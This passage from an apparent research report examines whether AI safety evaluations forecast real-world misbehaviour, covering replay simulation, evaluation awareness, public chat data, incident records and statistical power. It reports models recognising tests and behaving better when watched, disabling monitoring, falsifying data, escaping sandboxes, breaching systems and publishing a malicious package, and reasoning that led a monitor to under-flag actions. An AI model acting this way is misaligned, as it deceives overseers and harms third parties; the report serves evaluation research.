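| Only simulation right | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Only Challenging Prompts right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither right | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Simulation was wrong about only one of the large changes, so Challenging Prompts could have corrected it only once. In that case, both methods predicted that sexual content would fall in GPT-5.2, but it rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

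Challenging Prompts seems to add little once simulation's prediction is known. When simulation predicted a fall, the rate rose anyway in two of the five cases (40%) where Challenging Prompts predicted a rise, and in three of the ten (30%) where it also predicted a fall. These percentages are much too close to distinguish with so few cases. When simulation predicted a rise, Challenging Prompts never predicted a fall, so the same comparison can't be made.

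There is a little more evidence in the other direction, that simulation adds information to Challenging Prompts. When Challenging Prompts predicted a rise, the rate rose in seven of the nine cases where simulation also predicted one and in two of the five where it didn't. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that unusual about a quarter of the time.

Ties explain much of simulation's lead over Challenging Prompts. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change in extremism three times, and the researchers counted each tie as an error. Without extremism, simulation was right on 17 of 24 changes and Challenging Prompts on 16. Simulation was right on three of the five changes where they disagreed. The ties are still a real weakness, because Challenging Prompts failed to predict that extremist content would become 5.6 times as common in GPT-5.4.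 Harder extremism prompts might fix this, since every model already passes the current ones.

The 27 changes are also not independent. Each category appears three times, and two of simulation's three remaining wins are for violent wrongdoing. Successive changes share a measurement. If GPT-5.1's rate for some behaviour came out too high by chance, the measured rate would rise and then fall, and a method that predicted both changes would get credit twice for the same measurement error.

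The comparison with rates predicted from Challenging Prompts has a similar problem. Three of the nine categories account for almost all of simulation's advantage in the logarithmic score, and in two of them the fitted equation did not work properly. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the equation predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 11.4. For extremism, the three earlier models had no failures to fit the equation to. An equation fitted on ten models instead of three might have done much better.

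### Does simulation add anything to the previous rate?

The previous rate is the harder baseline to beat. Because the rates for all 20 categories are published, we can test it against the other forecast in a horse-race regression. The table shows a regression of the logarithm of GPT-5.4's actual rate on the logarithms of both forecasts, with standard errors in brackets.

| | All 20 categories | Without calculator hacking |
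|---|---|---|
| Weight on simulation | 0.45 (0.24) | 0.95 (0.22) |
| Weight on the previous rate | 0.43 (0.27) | −0.02 (0.23) |
| Variance explained by the previous rate alone | 76% | 78% |
| Variance explained by both | 80% | 90% |

With all the categories included, the two forecasts get about equal weight, and adding simulation to the previous rate explains four percentage points more of the variation. The gain is not quite significant at the 5% level. So simulation was the less accurate forecast, but it probably still contains some information that the previous rate lacks. Forcing the weights to sum to one gives simulation a weight of 0.32, with a standard error of 0.24.

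Without calculator hacking, the previous rate gets no weight and simulation adds 12 points, so simulation would encompass the previous rate. Dropping a method's worst failure after seeing it is not a fair test, but it shows that the answer depends on one behaviour out of 20, measured in one model. The standard errors also treat the categories as independent, although a single change in training can affect several kinds of dishonesty at once.

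Simulation can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour before release, which neither of the alternative methods can do. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so there was no previous rate to extrapolate and no set of prompts that had caused it before. Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit on simulated conversations with GPT-5.1 and found that it would have caught the behaviour before release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about three in 100,000 replies, and their audit of real traffic found none. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000, and almost certainly at least ten times. The audit therefore supports the prediction only if it catches any behaviour that appears ten times, and the main evidence that it does is that it is known to catch calculator hacking.

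### Where the errors came from

A forecast from replayed conversations can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by also using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users. Any gap between the rate of misbehaviour in that replay and the actual rate must come from the replay, not from a change in users' messages.

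Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed the mismatch. If they are right, the regression without calculator hacking may better indicate how the method will perform in future, but only another registered forecast can test this.

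The users' messages mattered less than expected. For a typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to the model's instructions during that time may explain some of this. Both the previous-rate baseline and simulation might therefore improve if they used only the last few weeks of the old model's traffic.

Agents that act through tools are harder to replay, because their next step depends on files and websites that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI instead uses another AI model to simulate the tools' responses. In a test on about 120,000 of its employees' Codex sessions, a judge saw one real and one simulated session and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated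 session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could also consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only network services.

### Evaluation awareness

A test may also predict badly because the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Suppose one model misbehaves in 4% of ordinary tasks and another in 2%, and both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If each recognised half of all tests, their scores would be 2% and 1%. These scores are too low but in the right order, and an analyst could rescale them. If the first model recognised 80% of tests and the second 20%, their scores would be 0.8% and 1.6%, and the worse model would look safer.

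*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports that in experiments, removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by giving records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asking whether each record came from a test. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. Tests were often identifiable by features of their format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py.

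Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment evaluation samples and 0.018% of real conversations. Metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given, occurred in 62% to 76% of alignment evaluation samples and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

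However, awareness probably doesn't explain why Challenging Prompts did worse than simulation. Those prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that its evaluations built from production traffic don't have this problem. The comparison of awareness rates also didn't include Challenging Prompts. Selection is a more likely cause, because prompts chosen because older models failed on them show how a new model handles old failures and may miss new ones. Awareness is a better explanation for poor predictions from invented scenarios, which the study did not include in its forecasting comparison.

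Newer models more often voice suspicion that they are being tested, including in simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned actions, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions.

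Some of Astra's apparent improvement could therefore come from recognising the simulation. OpenAI checked this by looking only at tasks where neither model voiced suspicion, and found a similar reduction of about 57%. It also notes that 0.76% is a poor comparison because several models produced the original sessions. It adds that metagaming was almost equally common in real and simulated work. A judge picked Astra's simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was fairly but not perfectly convincing. Both figures for flags come from simulations, and neither shows how well the forecast matched Astra's later conduct.

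Tests that used invented scenarios were worse at forecasting misbehaviour. In one of Apollo Research's tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Given this much awareness and only a few days of testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. A test score more than 99% lower might therefore add almost nothing to a forecast.

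The voiced rates may also understate how often models recognise evaluations. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Transformer makes the same point about Astra, which puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did.

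OpenAI tested its model o3 in a scenario that tempts it to falsify a log. Between a late stage of training and release, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to stop mentioning the oversight it was reacting to.

An analyst with enough models could add the awareness rate as a separate predictor alongside the test score. Even if awareness were unrelated to misbehaviour in ordinary use, it might improve the prediction by correcting the test score, as one economic forecast helped correct another in Fair and Shiller's example. This would work only as long as researchers can measure awareness, including awareness that models don't put into words.

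### A public substitute for private conversations

Only the developer has its users' conversations. To test how well outsiders could forecast misbehaviour without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Yu and colleagues used to estimate exposure to harmful content. The WildChat conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and took place in 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's recent traffic. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

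*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and 19 categories. Across all of them, rates on WildChat correlated at 0.65 with production rates. Part of that correlation again reflects which behaviours are common in every model. Ranking the five models within each category is more useful because it removes those differences. The average rank correlation was then 0.57, so WildChat rates do reflect differences between models. Testing on WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the old conversations contained none.

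Its forecasts were far worse for behaviours linked to tools and long tasks. In six such categories, including lying about tools and claiming to work in the background, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are too short to test these behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

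Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and graders need it to judge some of the categories. A grader can hardly tell that a model presented a guess as fact without seeing reasoning that shows it was a guess. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error across the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

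WildChat probably adds very little for OpenAI, which has the previous model's actual rates and its own recent traffic. An outside auditor has neither, so even a WildChat-based forecast that is wrong by a factor of two or three may be a clear improvement.

Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the auditing agent in the AuditBench experiments, the WildChat and Petri rankings correlated at 0.97. This is surprising because Petri generates long scenarios to provoke deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat consists mostly of brief everyday requests.

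They offer two explanations. Everyday behaviour may indicate how a model will act when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals, so that both tests measure the same general quality. Either way, someone who has one ranking of these 11 models learns almost nothing from the other. Newer models also scored better on both tests, so release date might predict much of either ranking, and the comparison did not control for it. The judge was an OpenAI model, which could favour OpenAI's own models, though a second OpenAI judge gave nearly the same order.

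### Failures too rare to replay

Replay works only for behaviour common enough to turn up in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happened once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. If a million replays showed no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on the true rate would still be three in a million, or 300 failures a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

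Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 gives an agent control of important systems, and the agent does something disastrous in one in 10,000 of those. The overall rate is then one disaster in ten million conversations. Replaying 100,000 risky conversations would produce about ten disasters, and dividing the disaster rate in that sample by 1,000 would estimate the overall rate.

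The risky conversations must already exist, though, and the evaluator must know in advance which ones they are. If a new model can do something no earlier model could, the old conversations won't include requests for it, so reweighting them won't help. Replaying a single reply also misses failures that build up over many steps and attackers who change tactics after each refusal.

Adversarial tests look for catastrophic failures, so comparing forecasts of everyday misbehaviour reveals little about their value. Challenging Prompts could add nothing to existing forecasts of harassment and still give the only warning of something much worse. OpenAI accordingly describes simulation as a complement to adversarial testing, not a replacement. But two weeks of production traffic contain too few catastrophic failures to score forecasts of them, so evidence that adversarial tests predict such failures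 has to come from other records, such as publicly reported incidents.

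## Real-world incidents as the outcome to predict

An incident is an event in which an AI system harmed someone or came close to doing so. The most direct way to validate a safety evaluation would be to show that models with worse scores go on to have more incidents than their compute, capability and developer's record would predict. No published study appears to have tested this. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates incidents in a market of AI providers, but it calculates their probability from each provider's investment in safety, market share and past incidents, without using evaluation scores. The paper assumes rather than shows that these factors affect incidents, though they would make a reasonable baseline for a real study.

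### What the records contain

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) combined it with lawsuits and companies' reports of misuse they had stopped, to make an index of how often leading AI systems go wrong or nearly do. It compared this index with a measure of use based on active users, volume of text processed and spending. Use rose much faster than incidents, so incidents per unit of use seem to be falling. But a trend for the whole industry can't show which models have more incidents, and the study describes its index as very noisy.

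The OECD runs a public monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes unauthorised access to three organisations' systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January.

Developers' disclosures contain more detail. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of all four cases, which happened during hacking exercises. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

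Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee that protected some data, and used URL shorteners to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found it in their records, marked as spam.

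*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) may be the most systematic collection, with 18 coded incidents documented between February and September 2026. In one of them, about 700 agents running on OpenAI's models took part in the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Deviant Machines* leaves out cases in which a person directed the misuse, so its data can't validate tests of how much a model helps human attackers. Only one incident involved an agent in public deployment, which published a blog post attacking a software maintainer. Lemieux and Abouzeid were less confident in that case than in any other that an AI agent had acted on its own.

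### Why the counts are hard to use

Incident records rarely show how much people used each model. Of the incidents Lemieux and Abouzeid coded, only those from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) included this figure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models were deliberately given internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

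If the runs were independent, a gap this large between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions but says they were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so an analyst could reasonably count 19 events, ten or only a few.

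Reporting also depends on how thoroughly developers search for incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. It noticed the fourth while assembling records for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review. A developer that searched less would report fewer incidents even if its models behaved no better. If the developers that search most thoroughly also have the best safety scores, the regression will understate how well the scores predict incidents.

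It can also be unclear which model was involved. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. The cause can be uncertain even when the model is known. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the models acted recklessly and, in some cases, showed biased reasoning by interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. A count of alignment failures would have risen from zero to three, although the events were the same.

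A simple count also gives a URL shortener the same weight as the PyPI attack. Yu and colleagues point out that some harms spread through society, so they may grow faster than the number of failures. An analyst could run separate regressions for minor and serious incidents, but should set the dividing line before seeing the scores.

### Tests built after the incidents

Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, although earlier system cards had described milder forms. It has since built tests that resemble the incidents. In one, the model is given a hacking exercise on a simulated internet that it can solve only by going outside the permitted scope. In another, it can't complete a coding or data task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in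 the first test and tried to get out of the sandbox in the second.

| Claude model | Severe harm in hacking test | Attempts to leave the sandbox | In one of the four incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Yes (early version) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | No |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | No |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | No |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | No |
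| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | No |

Mythos 5 clearly stands out on the hacking test, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did better on it than four of the five models with no incident. Sonnet 4.6, which also had no incident, scored worst on the sandbox test. But a model may have avoided an incident only because it was run less often in the misconfigured exercise, or not at all. Without a count of runs, the table can't show whether either test predicts incidents.

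The result for Mythos 5 is also not a held-out prediction, because Anthropic designed the hacking test after learning what Mythos 5 had done and drew on AISI's findings. In addition, the models took severely harmful actions only when they believed, correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

A third test simulated the attack on Hugging Face, but all eight models scored zero, so the test can't distinguish them. Anthropic also measured biased reasoning, which it found especially concerning in the PyPI incident. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while seven older models, including Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Someone comparing these averages would not have expected Mythos 5 to be involved in the worst incident, though its scores varied widely between runs.

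### Regressing the incident rate on scores

With better records, an analyst could use Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events:

log E(yᵢ) = log(useᵢ) + α + β₁bᵢ + β₂tᵢ

Here E(yᵢ) is the expected number of incidents for model i, bᵢ is its baseline score and tᵢ is its score on the new test, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour. The term log(useᵢ) is an offset, which means its weight is fixed at 1, so doubling a model's use doubles its expected incidents. As in the earlier regressions, β₂ shows whether the new test adds anything to the baseline. A one-unit rise in the new score multiplies the incident rate by e^β₂.

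Suppose one model has 12 incidents in 600 million conversations and another has four in 100 million. The second model has a third as many incidents but twice the rate per conversation. The data must also include models with no incidents, which incident databases leave out.

The unit for measuring use should match the type of incident. For agents, hours of work with internet access would be a better unit than conversations, because a single session can be very long. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours. Giving each developer its own constant would limit the comparison to models from the same developer, which would remove steady differences in how thoroughly developers report incidents.

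### How many incidents the regression needs

If incidents are independent and both scores are in standard deviations, the standard error of β₂ is approximately

1 / √(D(1 − r²))

where D is the total number of incidents and r is the correlation between the new test and the baseline. The number of conversations doesn't appear in the formula, because when events are rare, the precision depends on how many events occur.

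With 50 incidents and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of β₂ is 1/√18, or 0.236. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, β₂ must be 2.8 times its standard error, or 0.66. Since e^0.66 is 1.93, a one-standard-deviation rise on the new test must nearly double the incident rate at a fixed baseline score. The table gives the smallest detectable multiple for other cases.

| Independent incidents | Test uncorrelated with baseline | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.9 |
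|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Effects this large are possible. In AISI's exercise, the share of runs with an unsanctioned action was about seven times as high for Mythos 5 as for Sol. But incidents are seldom independent, and Lemieux and Abouzeid treat those from the same organisation and environment as related. If 50 incidents came in ten unrelated groups of five, they would provide about as much information as ten independent incidents. A difference of one standard deviation on the test would then have to multiply the rate by 4.4 when the correlation is 0.8.

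The number of models also limits precision. Suppose the 50 incidents come from 20 equally used models, whose incident rates typically differ by a factor of about 1.6 for reasons that neither score captures. The smallest detectable multiple then rises from 1.9 to about 2.3. Even with unlimited incidents from these 20 models, it would be about 1.7.

### When a good test prevents the incident

A successful test can look useless in this regression if developers act on its results. Suppose a test flags 10 of 40 equally used models. Without fixes, each flagged model would cause eight incidents a year, and each of the others two. The developers fix the flagged models and cut their rate by 75%, so every model now causes two incidents a year. The regression shows no relation between the original scores and incidents, although the fixes prompted by the test prevented 60 incidents that year. If the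 fixes had cut the rate by 90%, the models with the worst original scores would have had the fewest incidents, and the regression would have given the test a negative weight.

Medical researchers have the same problem with models that predict patients' outcomes. In the 1990s, researchers who trained models to predict deaths from pneumonia found that patients with asthma seemed to be at lower risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Medical researchers can sometimes account for treatment or study untreated patients. This is harder with AI models because there are only a few dozen of them, and developers try to fix serious problems before release.

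Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a possible example of prevented incidents. In spring 2026, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including tasks that rewarded cheating. It suspects that this kind of quality control prevented more severe incidents, but prevented incidents can't be observed.

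Anthropic therefore trained a research model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. This model carried out the simulated attack on Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the eight models in the earlier table never did. The experiment supports the company's suspicion because it shows how a model can behave without the fixes. But the training deliberately concentrated faulty environments, and the outcome was measured in another simulation.

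The easiest remedy is to record scores both before and after a fix. The later score is the right one for forecasting incidents because it comes from the model people use. The earlier score can help show whether the fix worked. In a regression that includes the later score, the earlier one should add nothing if the fix removed the underlying problem, but it may still predict incidents if the developer only taught the model to pass the test.

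Analysts can also count near misses, which are more common than incidents. In AISI's exercise, for example, a human maintainer refused the agent's malicious code, and a member of the public opened another suspicious file in an isolated environment. If near misses were 20 times as common as incidents, 50 incidents would come with 1,000 near misses. According to the earlier table, analysts could then detect an effect of about 1.2-fold instead of 1.9-fold, provided the near misses were independent. Analysts should keep the two counts separate, because a test may predict attempts without predicting which succeed.

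But near misses have their own reporting bias, because many become known only when a monitor catches them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic hid the reasoning from it. A count based on the monitor's original flags would have made Mythos 5 look safer than models whose reasoning influenced the monitor less.

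In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small share of users first, and can count problems before fixing them. The developer could also apply a fix to a random half of those users and compare the two groups. This works for faults that are both frequent and minor. Rare incidents may not appear at all during the trial. If a full release would lead to 50 incidents a year, a month with 5% of users would produce about 0.2 on average. For serious faults, no responsible developer would release a model that a test had flagged as seriously dangerous to find out whether the test was right.

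### Behaviour that depends on the surrounding system

Some researchers doubt that a test of the model alone can support claims about deployment at all. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the software around it, including its instructions and tools, and C is the setting, including its users and human oversight. They describe two medical products built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction directly, while the other has to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. The products behave differently although the model is identical, so no test of the model alone could tell them apart.

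They also tested three leading models with four sets of instructions, using 180 transcripts. Instructions designed to help users check answers raised one model to the top score for helping users do this, but had no measurable effect on another. The effect of changing S therefore depends on M, so an analyst can't always correct for it by adding the same amount to every model's score.

The incidents partly support the objection. When Anthropic replayed part of the transcript in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, the model acted against the company in about 69% of replays. With the same model, adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a firm instruction from the user reduced it to zero. The original incidents also required a misconfigured network and missing safeguards, which a score for the model would not reflect.

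But models also behave differently in the same situation. Anthropic went back to the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to the PyPI attack and replayed the next step with Mythos 5 and other models. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of its replays, compared with 100% for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Replaying a single step after another model's actions is an artificial test, but the software and setting were the same, so the difference came from the models.

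An evaluation doesn't have to determine deployed behaviour in order to improve a forecast of it. Training compute doesn't determine behaviour either, and it can still be a useful baseline signal. A test of the model adds information if models with worse scores tend to have more incidents across the products in which people use them. The objection is most serious when the surrounding system changes the order of the models, as a scaffold did with Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. An analyst can check for this by counting incidents separately for each product j:

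log E(yᵢⱼ) = log(useᵢⱼ) + α + β₁bᵢ + β₂tᵢ + γsⱼ + δtᵢsⱼ

Here sⱼ is 1 if the product has a monitor that can block actions and 0 if it doesn't. The test's weight is β₂ without a monitor and β₂ + δ with one. If δ cancels β₂, the test helps predict incidents only in unmonitored products. Estimating δ takes more incidents than estimating β₂ alone, and existing records are too small even for the regression without δ.

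A developer can avoid part of the problem by testing the whole product, with the instructions, tools and safeguards its users will have. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the claim in this way, and accept that tests of the model remain useful for what they measure. A whole-product score may go out of date whenever the developer changes the product's software, whereas a model's score can help in assessing every product built on that model.

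## When added information changes a decision

Better forecasts of misbehaviour or incidents are useful only if someone acts on them. A test with incremental validity is still useless in practice if every result it could give would lead to the same decision. A test's practical worth is its value of information, which is how much lower the expected loss is when people decide after seeing the result instead of before. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, credit the general definition to Blackwell in 1953 and to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961.

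Zhang and Esposito apply the idea to a firm that evaluates an AI agent already in use. If the firm has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation doesn't reduce its losses and only adds the cost of evaluating. Their data come from an agent that conducts job interviews. Over five months, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in batches, roughly every two weeks. The firm changed the agent's behaviour in production only three times, and no entry in its change log cites an evaluation finding. They think the firm was probably limited more by its capacity for repairs than by a lack of information, although the record would look the same if the firm had a policy of bundling many repairs into a few updates.

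### A release decision

Suppose that after all the existing tests, a new model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing a flawed model causes a loss of 100, and delaying the release long enough to find and fix any flaw causes a loss of 8. Releasing now has an expected loss of 5, so the developer releases the model. Delaying would be better only if the chance of a flaw were above 8%.

A new test catches 60% of flawed models and raises false alarms on 10% of sound ones. Of 1,000 such models, 50 would be flawed and 950 sound, so the test would flag 30 flawed models and 95 sound ones. A flagged model therefore has a 24% chance (30/125) of being flawed, and the developer should delay it. The 125 delays cost 1,000 in total and the 20 missed flaws cost 2,000, so the expected loss per model falls from 5 to 3. The developer should pay up to 2 per model for the test.

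| | 10% false alarms | 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw after a positive result | 24% | 5.9% |
| Chance of a flaw after a negative result | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Best decision after a positive result | Delay | Release |
| Expected loss with the test | 3 | 5 |

With a 50% false alarm rate, the test is still informative, because a positive result raises the chance of a flaw and a negative one lowers it. But the developer releases either way, so the test has no value for this decision. At the same detection rate, this is true whenever the false alarm rate exceeds about 36%.

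The value of the better test also depends on how likely the developer already thinks a flaw is. If the developer put the chance at 1% after the existing tests, a positive result on the better test would raise it to only 5.7%, and the developer would release anyway. If the chance were 20%, a negative result would lower it to 10%, and the developer would delay anyway. The better test can change the decision only if the chance beforehand is between about 1.4% and 16%.

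Time spent testing also counts as a loss. If the 8 represents eight weeks of delay at 1 per week, a two-week test that holds up the release adds a loss of 2, which cancels the gain. The same test would be worthwhile if it could run alongside other work.

### What medicine learned from biomarkers

Medical researchers have argued for years about how to decide whether a new biomarker, such as a blood protein, is worth measuring when doctors already know a patient's age, symptoms and history. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a forecast gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops the disease than to a random patient who doesn't. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

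A useful marker may hardly change the AUC if the existing forecast is already good. Let d be the distance between the average scores of sick and healthy patients, in standard deviations. If the old forecast and the new marker are unrelated within each group and normally distributed, their distances combine as

d = √(d_old² + d_new²)

A marker with a distance of 0.5 has an AUC of 0.64 on its own. Adding it to a forecast with an AUC of 0.80 raises the distance from 1.19 to 1.29 and the AUC to only 0.82. If the forecast already has an AUC of 0.95, the marker raises the AUC by less than 0.005. *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers* found the same pattern in simulations.

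A small rise in AUC can change a decision. In the release example, suppose flawed models average the same 0.5 standard deviations higher than sound models on a safety score. A model scoring two standard deviations above the average for sound models would then have an 11% chance of being flawed, up from 5%, which is enough to justify delaying its release.

Researchers also noticed that markers with statistically significant weights often failed to raise the AUC significantly. Vickers and co-authors blamed the AUC's "vastly inferior statistical properties". Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) reply in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* that the simulations behind this claim misused a standard method for comparing AUCs.

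The AUC covers many thresholds that no doctor would use. *Research Needed to Support Clinical Use of Biomarkers as Prognostic Indicators* gives a heart failure example in which two blood markers raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.73. The decision depended on whether a patient had at least a 10% chance of dying within a year. At that threshold, the markers raised the share of deaths correctly predicted from 60.4% to 65.6%, and the share of survivors correctly classified from 68.8% to 69.4%. If 100 of 1,000 patients died, doctors would correctly predict about five more deaths and raise about five fewer false alarms.

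### How useless markers passed

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* recounts how dissatisfaction with the AUC led Pencina and colleagues to propose the net reclassification improvement (NRI) in 2008. The NRI checks whether a new marker moves predicted risks in the right direction:

NRI = P(up | event) − P(down | event) + P(down | no event) − P(up | no event)

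In the version without risk categories, every rise or fall in predicted risk counts equally, however small. The measure quickly became popular, but a forecast can score better on it by making its predictions too extreme.

Suppose an old forecast correctly gives 1,000 patients a 5% risk and another 1,000 a 15% risk. A new forecast adds no information but changes 5% to 3% and 15% to 20%. Of the 200 patients who fall ill, 150 have moved up and 50 down, which contributes 0.50 to the net reclassification improvement (NRI). Of the 1,800 who stay well, 950 have moved down and 850 up, which contributes 0.06. The NRI is therefore 0.56, although the new forecast ranks patients as before and its risks are wrong.

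Adding useless predictors to a model fitted on limited data can also produce a misleadingly positive net reclassification index (NRI). Pepe and Janes (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, report results on 9,581 cases that were not used to fit the models. Adding four useless markers lowered the AUC by 0.012, yet the category-free NRI was 0.129 and statistically significant (p < 0.001). Testing on held-out data usually protects against overfitting, but it did not prevent this error. In a simulation, Hilden and Gerds (*A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*) found that the NRI could favour another forecast over the model that had generated the data.

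*The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* (Pepe, Fang and colleagues, 2013) attributes the problem to the NRI not being a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster can improve the score by reporting something other than the true probabilities. The Brier score, AUC-type measures and net benefit can't become large merely because a forecast is miscalibrated. An analyst of AI evaluations who counts how many models a new test moves towards the right risk category could easily reinvent the NRI, and with a few dozen models, overfitting would be severe.

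### Decision curves

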